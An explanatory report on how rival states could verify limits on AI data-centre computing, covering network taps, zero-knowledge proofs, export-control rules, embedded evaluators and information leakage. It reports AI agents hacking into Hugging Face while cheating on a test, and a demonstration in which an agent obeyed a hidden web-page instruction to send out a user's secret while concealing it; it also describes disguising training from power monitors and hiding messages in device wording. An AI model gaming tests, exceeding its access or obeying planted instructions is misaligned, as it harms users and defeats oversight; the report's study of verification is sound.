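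An operator that can't supply the original data has clearly failed the check. But if a re-run gives a different result, the operator may have lied or the equipment may have made an error. If one honest check in 10,000 failed for technical reasons, 3,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every three days. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate these cases, but leaves the procedure for others to work out.

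The equipment looks inexpensive. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the outside connections would cost less than 0.01% as much as the whole data centre. Taps between the chips would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, even though they would examine only random samples of the traffic. MIRI estimates that the parts for blocking secret transmissions would cost less than 1% as much as the chips and their equipment. For a $1 billion data centre, these estimates come to less than $100,000 for the taps on the outside connections, $2 million to $15 million for the taps between the chips and less than $10 million for blocking transmissions.

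Researchers who favour the approach made these estimates, which cover purchase costs but not years of guards' wages. The figure for the outside taps also depends on how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, which Cankaya still lists as an open question. The design's requirement that the whole system cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally 1%, is only a target.

Cankaya's fallback is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The inspecting party would then need no computers inside the building to examine the operator's data. In one published test, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model took about 13 minutes on one GPU. Proving every request would be far too slow, but proving a random sample is more practical. By Cankaya's figures, a company with 200,000 GPUs could set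 aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the inspecting party could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

That would be excellent for a limit on the total amount of hidden computing. A ban on helping anyone build a biological weapon would need something stricter, because the company in the example handles about 17 billion requests a day and up to 4.8 million of them could still break the rules.

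Larger models would need more GPUs for the same number of proofs, perhaps ten times as many for a model 100 times the size. Existing proofs also usually reveal the model's general structure, and they cannot yet efficiently reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

### What engineers have built

Amodo has tested whether ordinary hardware can compute hashes fast enough. In Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a server with 32 processor cores received data over a connection running at 400 gigabits a second, or about 50 gigabytes a second:

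| Size of each packet | Result |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | No hash function kept up |
| 512 bytes | None kept up, though the gap was smaller |
| 1,500 bytes | All except BLAKE3 kept up |
| 9,000 bytes | All kept up |

AI data centres often use large packets, so this result is promising. But the test did not include an operator trying to defeat the tap. Such an operator might send a burst of tiny packets so that the server missed some, leaving a gap in the log.

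The choice of hash function causes another problem. The two fastest, SipHash and AES-GMAC, need a secret key. Amodo sees this as an advantage, because only the inspecting party's device could then produce a valid hash. But in the design with glass splitters, the operator has to compute the same hashes to check the tap, so it needs the key too. Anyone with the key may be able to find two inputs with the same hash, which would defeat the purpose of the commitment. BLAKE3 doesn't need a key, but it was fast enough only for the largest packets.

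Amodo also tried a specialised network processor from Nvidia, which reached only about 162 gigabits a second. The server is fast enough for some connections, but each connection would need its own server, and the newest connections run at up to four times the speed that Amodo tested. Amodo plans to try chips that it can wire for this one task, which would probably take up much less space. Cankaya expects mid-range versions of these chips to be fast enough.

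Other parts are at an earlier stage. Amodo is still building a pilot system for re-running work, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support Scher and Thiergart's idea of slow connections between groups of chips. In these experiments, limits on the connections distinguished training from inference on real AI hardware. Amodo has built a prototype that imposes such a limit on each tray of chips.

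Lucid Computing, a start-up, is preparing the most complete test of this approach. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that will keep using them for its own work. The system has to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. It combines confidential computing with power measurements, a device that limits network traffic and a separate chip that checks the server's built-in software before the server starts. Another computer compares this evidence with the declared jobs and issues a signed receipt.

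The institute will choose how to attack the system without showing Lucid the plan beforehand. The attackers may try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, replace components or send data out secretly. To pass, the system has to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%, and detect both movement of the chips and network traffic above an agreed limit. Lucid also has to fix every serious software flaw the attackers find. The project has 18 months, and the two organisations agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

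The test has no results yet. Lucid says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody knows how to expand it from 16 chips to 100,000. Still, the test should be more informative than another design, because people free to choose their methods will try to break a complete system while it does real work. Lucid cites a review by Amodo which found good progress on the algorithms for re-running work, but not on securing the computers that would do it, installing taps reliably or auditing the buildings. The review also found that nobody had begun attacking a re-running system to find its weaknesses.

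### Who guards the devices

Some of the hope for these devices comes from the idea that they could replace inspectors. They might replace inspectors who read code and logs, but they would create new work for others:

| Task | Could devices do it? |
|---|---|
| Reading code, training data and customers' requests | Probably, if re-running and sampling work as planned |
| Checking the declared jobs | Probably, if the log is complete |
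| Confirming that no cable bypasses the taps | No, someone has to look |
| Preventing tampering between visits | Partly, but someone has to inspect the cameras and respond to alarms |
| Finding undeclared data centres | No |

Cankaya writes that the MIRI design requires the inspecting party to know at all times who enters the data centre and which equipment they touch. It also has to monitor the outside of the building and the cables to its taps, and watch for suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors make random checks of the splitters and other simple parts, and may take some to a laboratory without warning.

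These devices would require about as much access as seals, cameras and permanent inspectors. They would spare the operator the two most intrusive levels of access, in which outsiders read its logs and then its code, data and weights. This is a large improvement for an AI company, because a guard who checks cables cannot easily steal a model. A military operator would gain less, because foreign guards would still learn the site's location, size and daily routine, and would be standing next to the machines.

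The devices also make some security problems worse. RAND and the SL5 standard call for as few people and as little unnecessary equipment as possible near the weights of the most valuable models. MIRI's design would let computers built by a rival state process those weights in the sealed room. The operator would have to rely on the walls, the splitters and its own guards to keep the secrets inside.

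Customers might also object. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would normally place the tap where the customer's data is no longer encrypted, and the operator would have to keep that data for as long as the agreement required. A chatbot company could then no longer promise to delete conversations promptly. Lucid's design avoids this by recording measurements of the traffic instead of its contents, but that leaves much less for anyone to re-run.

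### How soon states could rely on them

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This is fairly optimistic, given that they assume fast progress in algorithms, training across many small sites and secret military uses of AI. But the five years would start only when governments or companies began that effort. Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper, give no date. They found a plausible solution to every difficulty they identified, but expect that states could get around all these technologies for now.

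*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a few engineers could build a demonstration tap in months. This is compatible with the longer forecasts, because a demonstration does not have to survive years in a building controlled by a hostile state. Governments would also have to manufacture the devices in large numbers, agree on who installs them and train people to guard them.

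IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government set up a consortium with industry to build and deploy prototypes. According to Free Times, the government currently considers the technology too immature to support an international treaty. A state that wanted an agreement before the devices were ready would have to let inspectors see more, or accept rules that are easier to check.

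## What access outsiders have today

Some outsiders already enter data centres, or at least receive detailed reports on them. These cases show what operators and governments have accepted in practice, which is better evidence than what they say they would accept. However, most of the access that AI companies granted in 2026 was to their models and staff, not their chips. An evaluator could learn a great deal from such access without finding out what 10,000 chips were used for in the previous month.

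### Auditors that operators hire

Business customers rarely inspect a data centre themselves and usually rely on an auditor's report that the operator has paid for. In a common American format called SOC 2, an accounting firm examines whether the operator has suitable security controls and, in the fuller version, whether those controls worked over several months. The auditor might look at visitor logs, cameras and the list of staff who can open each door. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the full report.

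Data centre operators accept security audits because customers ask for them. These audits show that an outsider can check a working data centre's security without shutting it down. But the auditor checks whether the operator protects its customers' data and has no reason to find out what the customers compute, so a site could pass during a forbidden training run. The operator also chooses the auditor and helps decide what the audit covers.

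### Reports and visits in exchange for American chips

The US government has asked foreign data centres for much more, because it controls the supply of chips they want. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Data Center Validated End-User authorization, which spared approved data centres from needing a licence for each shipment. The rule, in the Federal Register (2024), set out what an operator would have to provide in return:

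| When | What the operator provides |
|---|---|
| With the application | Current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it; security plans; network design; how much compute each kind of use needs; ties to companies on American blacklists |
| Every six months | The chips it holds; when they arrived and who received them; how it is using its compute; its customers and what they use |
| On request | Its records, including at the site, and visits by American officials to check that it is keeping to the conditions |

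Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would review each application, and the operator's government had to give assurances that the technology would be used safely. The United States could also set conditions, such as a limit on the computing power the data centre sold to certain countries.

These reports resemble the register used in compute accounting, but the rule gave American officials no technical way to check the entries. They would have had to take the operator's description largely on trust, and they would have received it late. A site with 10,000 H100s could have completed a 10²⁵ FLOP run in January without having to report on that month until 15 July.

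The rule is better evidence of what the US government wanted than of what operators would accept. BIS expected only ten applications, and abolished the authorization in November 2026, just over two years after creating it. Data centres in China could not apply.

An older, more general version of the programme does cover China and, according to National Law Review, remains available. It lets approved companies import certain American goods, and officials consider whether an applicant agrees to on-site reviews. In 2024 the approved companies included the Chinese branches of two American firms, AMD and Applied Materials, as well as AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes chipmaking equipment. This is probably the closest existing practice to letting a rival's inspectors in. But the reviews concern imported goods at commercial sites whose owners applied to take part, which is very different from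 checking the work of a national AI project.

Governments don't always let foreign officials visit companies to check how they use imported goods. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, it warned that it might tighten controls on companies whose governments prevented American officials from making these checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. A country seeking to inspect a rival's data centres under a treaty might have no comparable exports to withhold.

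### The Gulf states and China

In May 2025 the United States agreed to large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The deals included strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of buyers, according to a legal advisory on Mondaq.

The United States has since eased trade with the Emirates. Freifeld reported for Reuters that from July 2026 the Emirati government and approved companies could obtain AI chips without a licence. The approved companies included the Emirati firms G42 and Core42, and American firms operating there, such as Amazon and xAI. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a system that approves each company by name, and lists the country's commitments to protect American technology among the reasons for the change. The country's status as a major defence partner was another reason. The Emirates got chips more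 easily partly because the United States already trusted them, so the agreement is weak evidence about what rivals would accept.

American rules also require some information from buyers in China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications to export certain chips. Under this policy, the buyer has to show that it has sufficient security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they leave. The law firm Pillsbury says the application covers the physical security of the chips and how the buyer screens customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The laboratory can choose which sample to test from each batch, and no company based in China may control the laboratory.

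A Chinese buyer therefore has to tell a rival government how it guards its chips and checks its customers, which is more than many people might expect China to tolerate. But all the physical testing takes place in the United States, and once the chips are in China, the rule relies mainly on what the buyer has said.

### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding even though public comment is open until 19 January 2027. Foreign data centres that already rent more than the permitted amount of computing power to companies based in China, or in certain other countries, have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence if they want to continue.

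The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change. It is therefore not enough for an exporter to check the data centre's customers once, before the sale.

Exporters must obtain records that include whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls the data centre's customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre refuses to supply this information, the exporter is presumed under the rule to know of a violation. The data centre can keep its customer list private, but it may then be unable to buy more chips.

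Holland & Knight point out that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that is training models for a Chinese company, so an operator needs to know more than the names of its direct customers. A bill for computing time would not show whom the models were for, so the operator would have to ask what the customer was training and for whom. A dishonest customer could lie, and the operator would have trouble detecting it without looking at the customer's work.

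At the limit of about 760 H100s, a customer would need just over a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer could try to rent 700 chips from each of ten data centres, which would together finish the run in about six weeks if the slow connections between them caused no delay. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so this might well be illegal. But each operator would see only its own 700 chips, and might not know that the other nine sites were involved.

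The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it supported a bill to expand its authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has the power to impose everything in the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also calls some of BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable.

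The United States used a single rule to abolish an authorization that provided for visits to data centres and to request more information about the centres' customers. BIS can still make visits a condition of individual licences, but the new controls depend much more on suppliers' records than on visits by officials.

### Tracking where chips go

Other measures would help outsiders count chips without entering data centres. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in America if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports list the companies involved, the product, its computing performance, the quantity and the date. They would give BIS a partial register of new chips in those countries, but would not cover chips that had arrived earlier.

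Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia could collect this information without giving a foreign state any access, although it might later share the reports.

The proposed Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require mechanisms that track the location of exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026 with overwhelming support, and the Senate included a version in its annual defence bill, according to the advisory on Mondaq. If it became law, BIS might learn without an on-site visit that chips had moved, but it would still not know what they were being used for.

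### What European regulators can demand

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission access general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and penalise companies that refuse. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. A company must notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), because the Act presumes that a model trained with this much compute could pose risks across the EU.

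The Commission can demand documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's ordinary interface or other technical means, including the source code. Companies that refuse face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

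An American developer that wants to sell in Europe already has to tell a European regulator about its largest training runs. But the developer calculates the size of each run itself, and testing the finished model cannot confirm the figure. The regulator can evaluate models, but that power does not let it count chips in a data centre in Texas. A model that a company or government kept entirely for its own use outside Europe could fall outside the rules. The regulator's powers were four months old in December 2026, so there had been little time to see what happens when a company resists.

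### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, they and Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House, pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see.

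Anthropic has given outsiders the most access so far. In October it announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun working inside the company. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

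Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, except for redactions | None named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier | METR |

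Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms give reviewers more freedom than Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

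Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Its examples of sensitive information include compute and training. It wants evaluators to study such material privately and then publish their evidence and conclusions. The devices that report only a verdict have much the same purpose, but here six people examine the material, and Anthropic has to trust them to keep the sensitive details private.

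This access would only partly help METR verify a cap on FLOP. The usual estimate of a training run's size starts from the model's parameter count. If Anthropic counts that number as part of the architecture, METR would have to work from the company's records of chip time. Checking those records independently would require evidence from the data centres. Anthropic runs much of its work in buildings owned by cloud companies, so it would need their permission to let METR in.

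The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But it is paying for the evaluation work by the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR looks more independent, though Anthropic still chose it.

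Anthropic compared METR's access to regulators' practice of placing permanent examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic agreed to the access voluntarily and could presumably end it, while a bank cannot switch regulators if it dislikes an examiner's conclusions.

OpenAI took longer, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. They could do so and still fall short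 of Altman's promise, which was much stronger than the accord's pledge to use outside auditors.

Outside evaluators have already produced useful work. METR and Redwood Research documented an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. METR also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it moved into the company's offices. But OpenAI and Anthropic both had reasons to cooperate, including public pressure after their models broke into other organisations' systems. It is not yet clear how much access they would allow if an evaluator were about to recommend stopping a valuable training run.

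### Why a chosen auditor is not a rival's inspector

These arrangements differ in who chooses the outsider and in what a refusal costs:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | What a refusal could cost | Would the outsider learn what the chips did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security audit | The operator | Customers | No |
| The abolished authorization for data centres | The US government | Easier access to American chips | Partly, from the operator's reports |
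| The November 2026 rule | Suppliers, following American rules | Future supplies of chips | Mostly who used them |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | A large fine | Only what the company's documents show |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | The AI company | Its reputation | Perhaps, if the company shares its records |
| A treaty between rivals | The other state, subject to objections | The agreement | Yes, if the inspections work |

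Anthropic has given six outsiders company computers and access to internal systems, which probably exposes more of its secrets than letting an inspector read serial numbers would. A company that allows this can't plausibly argue that every outsider in the building is an intolerable risk, though it could still object to a particular outsider or to one it didn't choose.

That objection is much stronger when the inspector works for a rival state, which could use what it learns in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman warn. METR has no army and does not sell a competing model, so it has little to gain from knowing a data centre's vulnerabilities. We can therefore learn almost nothing from METR's access to Anthropic about how dangerous a Chinese inspector would be to the United States, or an American one to China.

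The export rules are better evidence about governments, because the inspector is a state that the inspected companies did not choose. They suggest that companies and governments will accept considerable scrutiny if they get something valuable in return. But the United States receives information under these rules without providing similar information about its own data centres. A treaty with China would require it to accept the inspections it asks of others, and American officials privately balked at that during the Cold War.

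AI companies could provide better evidence without involving a rival. Anthropic or OpenAI could ask a cloud company to let METR, an evaluator they trust, count the chips at one site, choose entries from the usage log and check them against the work the chips did. If the companies refused, that would show they were worried about more than foreign spies. If they agreed, METR could find out how much it needed to see, although the harder question of whether to admit a rival would remain.

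The United States and China have publicly discussed much less than this. Bessent's two ideas before the November summit, exchanging testing methods and reporting serious incidents, would let each government keep its models private and choose which incidents to report. Neither idea would require either country to let the other's officials into its data centres.

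## What a narrow answer still reveals, and how much doubt is acceptable

Suppose the United States and China could check each other's data centres with devices that reported only a verdict. They would still have to agree on how much a rival may learn from a long series of verdicts, and on how often a verdict may be wrong. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that these two problems make each other worse.

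### How harmless reports add up

In the agreement Daley imagines, both countries keep building AI but warn each other before large training runs. A jointly governed office receives narrow records of how each side uses its chips. One record might be harmless, but a series would show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, and gaps in the series would show how often its chips break down. A rival could combine the records with power use, satellite images, hiring, publications and shipments of parts, and might estimate when the next model will be ready or how quickly the government could mobilise its chips in a crisis.

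The detector that Kimpson and colleagues propose looks for the regular cycle of a training run in power readings. The cycle's length depends on the model's size, how the developer divides the model among the chips, and how fast the connections are. The cycle slows when a chip overheats or a connection clogs. A rival with the raw readings would struggle to work out the model's size, because so many things affect the cycle, but could easily see that the developer had changed something or that the hardware was failing. If the meter kept its readings and sent out only an alarm, the rival would learn much less.

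Cloud companies already limit customers' access to hardware measurements. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) mentions an attack called GateBleed, which exploits tiny delays as parts of a chip power up again. An intruder can use these delays to reconstruct private data and the route a request took through a model. A site's main power meter is far too slow to record such delays, so the attack is weak evidence about what meters reveal. But it does suggest that engineers can't easily predict what a measurement will give away.

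Daley adds that a rival can store the records and analyse them later with better AI, so a cautious state has to assume the worst about what they contain. This worry is more serious for some records than others. Few people in 2031 will care that a laboratory was training a model in March 2026, but a record of how military computing rose during a crisis could help an enemy recognise the next crisis.

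### Putting a number on leakage

The usual measure of leakage is mutual information, which is the average amount that a message reveals about a hidden fact. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses a version of it for AI systems that argue in front of a judge:

leakage = I(Q; M | X)

Q is the hidden fact, M is the set of messages the judge sees, and X is what the judge already knew from the task. The leakage is zero if a judge who knows X can learn nothing more about Q from M.

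For example, suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory has begun training its next model. Each week the laboratory reports whether its chips were more than 80% busy. The answer is "yes" in 90% of weeks when it is training the model and in 30% of other weeks. A single "yes" raises the rival's estimate from 50% to 75%. On average, the first report reveals about 0.3 of the one bit needed to settle the question. Four "yes" reports in a row would raise the estimate to about 99%, if the training were the only link between one week's figure and the next.

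This measure counts what the messages contain, even if the judge doesn't notice it, so in principle it covers what a better system might extract from stored records years later. But someone has to name a secret before anyone can measure how much of it leaks. X also has to include everything else the rival knows, which the inspected state can only guess.

Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He does not think this shows that a whole monitoring system could protect its secrets from a hostile state, which could ask repeated questions and combine the answers with its own intelligence.

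A single yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), a paper on proving that a person wrote a text, describes a check that reveals only this bit at each step. It also calculates the minimum that any useful check must reveal, which is about 0.81 bits if the check never rejects an honest writer and wrongly accepts 5.8% of forgeries.

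Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the inspecting party chooses the questions. It could ask whether the largest run exceeded half the limit, then a quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Ten answers would give the size of the run to within about a thousandth of the limit. An agreement should therefore settle the questions in advance.

A rigged device could also leak information through its choice of wording. For example, it could answer "as declared" instead of "no violation found", which means the same thing, to signal that a secret project had started. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that an auditor may be unable to detect this, even if the auditor knows exactly how often each message should occur. The paper proposes a single standard message for each decision the receiver has to make.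 If the system then sends the wrong standard message 1% of the time, it reveals at most 0.02 bits about a secret that is equally likely to be true or false. This supports the rule in Cankaya's design that both sides agree on the format of every answer.

### Which secrets a speed limit protects

The two sides could also limit how much data the monitoring equipment can send. At a limit of one kilobit a second, equipment rigged to send stolen secrets could send 1,000 × 86,400 bits, or about 10.8 megabytes, in a day. The table shows how long various secrets would take to send at this limit and at one 1,000 times lower. All the sizes except the key's are illustrative.

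| Secret | Size | At 1 kilobit a second | At 1 bit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | A quarter of a second | 4 minutes |
| A training method in ten lines of code | 500 bytes | 4 seconds | About an hour |
| The names of 1,000 customers | 30 kilobytes | 4 minutes | 3 days |
| A log of 100,000 jobs | 10 megabytes | 22 hours | 2.5 years |
| Weights of a model with a billion parameters | 1 gigabyte | 3 months | 250 years |
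| Weights of a model with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 250 years | 250,000 years |

A limit of one kilobit a second protects the weights of a very large model extremely well, but it does not protect anything short enough to fit on a page. Even the lower limit would delay the theft of a key by only a few minutes. To keep a key safe for a year, the two sides would have to limit the equipment to about one bit every 34 hours.

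A leaked encryption key can expose much larger secrets, such as a model's weights if a rival has already copied them in encrypted form some other way. Operators should therefore keep keys where the monitoring equipment cannot read them. A thief could also send out a large model's answers, about 3.9 gigabytes of text a year, and use them to train a cheaper model. That model would probably be worse than the original, but the thief would not have to spend 250 years sending out the original's weights.

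The limit is harder to enforce if the equipment's output contains small, unexplained differences that could hide data. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that statistical checks can restrict such hidden messages but cannot stop them completely, so an exact re-run is safer.

### Checking what the inspectors collected

Daley wants monitoring systems to have what he calls "filterability". The system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspecting party collected, kept and disclosed. It would not be enough for inspectors to promise to ignore whatever else they see.

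Checking what inspectors collected is probably the easiest part. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes using a glass splitter, which can give both sides the same copy of whatever leaves the building. The design is at an early stage, but most of the remaining work is ordinary engineering.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype called CORDE, which records every message before a protected AI system sends it. In one demonstration, a user told an AI agent a secret and asked it not to share it. The agent then read a web page with a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside address without telling the user. It did so, and its answer to the user contained only some opening hours. But CORDE had recorded the outgoing message, so the user could find out later. A record like this could deter an inspecting party that feared exposure, but it could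 not undo a leak.

Nobody has a good way to check what the inspectors kept. They could prove that they had wiped one computer, but not that they had no copy on another. It is safer to give them only fingerprints of the data, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes. MIRI's draft treaty would instead send unfiltered reports to both governments. Daley acknowledges that even a perfect filter would not restrict what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

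### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would occasionally have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work and about the text of the treaty. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

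An invented example shows why science could not settle the dispute. Suppose the instruments left 50 unexplained tremors a year, and one of them was a secret test. If inspectors picked tremors at random, three inspections would have a 6% chance of including the test, and seven would have 14%. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But no seismologist could say whether 6% or 14% was enough, because that depended on how much the Soviet Union would lose if caught and how much the United States would suffer from a missed test. Better instruments might have helped more than extra inspections. If they had left only ten unexplained tremors, three inspections would have had a 30% chance of including the test.

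Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how politicians used real technical doubts in arguing over a test ban. If a state sets off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the tremor is much weaker. Opponents of a ban assumed that the Soviet Union could do this easily. Supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other signs. Both sides had technical arguments, but they could not determine from the evidence how much risk to accept.

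Governments would face similar choices about AI. They could require a system to detect an undeclared training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with 90% probability before it was half finished, and to raise no more than one false alarm a year. Engineers could test whether a system met this standard, but governments would have to choose the numbers. They would also have to decide how to count a run split among several sites, and when better algorithms had made the limit too high. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without more training.

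A demand for more certainty can also be a way to block an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level includes surprise inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. They say this level is not yet feasible, so a politician who insisted on it today would in effect be rejecting the agreement while appearing cautious.

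### What a missed violation and a false alarm would cost

Results from Kimpson and colleagues show how hard it can be to interpret an alarm. In their simulations, the best disguise they found hid training from the power meter in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs, with one false alarm in every 1,000 days of permitted work. In small experiments, a developer using the disguise needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to train an equally good model.

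If a country had 50 monitored sites, this detector would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Suppose that once in ten years, one of the sites hides a month-long training run. The chance that a particular site is cheating on any given day is then about 0.016%. Only about one alarm in eight would be real, even though the detector is right about permitted work 99.9% of the time.

What a government should do about an alarm depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, M the cost of ignoring a real violation and F the cost of punishing an innocent state, the government should respond when:

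p > F / (F + M)

A government that considers a needless response as bad as a missed violation should respond only if the probability of a violation, p, exceeds 50%. One that considers a missed violation nine times as bad should respond above 10%, so a single alarm would be enough. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether to respond even if they trust the same detector.

People who disagree about the danger of AI will also disagree about M. If an agreement only provides warning, a missed run means an unpleasant surprise. For MIRI, which thinks a single run could lead to human extinction, M is so large that almost any suspicion justifies a response. A disguise that requires 3.7 times as much compute falls far short of the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart want, though it might satisfy a government that only wanted to discourage cheating.

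F depends on the response. Asking the operator for an explanation does little harm, so it makes sense even when the alarm is probably false, but cancelling the agreement requires much stronger evidence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if its members treated every technical fault as cheating, but that a state would risk less by cheating if it could blame a malfunction. It recommends that the two sides agree in advance on a series of steps that each reveal more, with the last establishing whether the cause was error or malice.

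Waiting for a second alarm could help. If false alarms were independent from day to day, a second alarm at the same site the next day would raise the chance of a real violation from one in eight to about 99%. But a permitted job with a rhythm like training could trigger the detector every day, and then the second alarm would add almost no evidence and someone would have to look at the job.

False alarms therefore expose secrets as well as damaging trust. If an inspector had to read code after each one, an honest country with 50 sites would expose code about 18 times a year. A rival could also pretend to be suspicious to see more. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, because states tend not to accuse a violator that a great power protects. With this detector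 alone, an automatic rule would cause about as many unnecessary inspections a year as the annual total New START allowed. The rule would need a much lower rate of false alarms or a simple intermediate check.

Speed matters as much as accuracy. A check every 90 days could find a month-long run two months after it had finished. By then the developer could have copied the model elsewhere, so the other side would find out too late to prevent it.

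The two governments would probably judge the evidence themselves. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Who Watches?* examined 31 arms control agreements and found that in those between two parties, the parties themselves ran 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms. Agreements with more members used treaty organisations and other outside bodies more often. A joint office like the one Daley imagines would therefore be unusual between two rivals, and each government might still trust its own analysts more.

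### Whether doubt has to lead to demands for more access

Daley describes a feedback loop that could prevent an agreement:

1. A state worries about spying and restricts what inspectors may see.
2. The other state becomes less certain that it is complying.
3. Politicians and officials whose support the agreement needs use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

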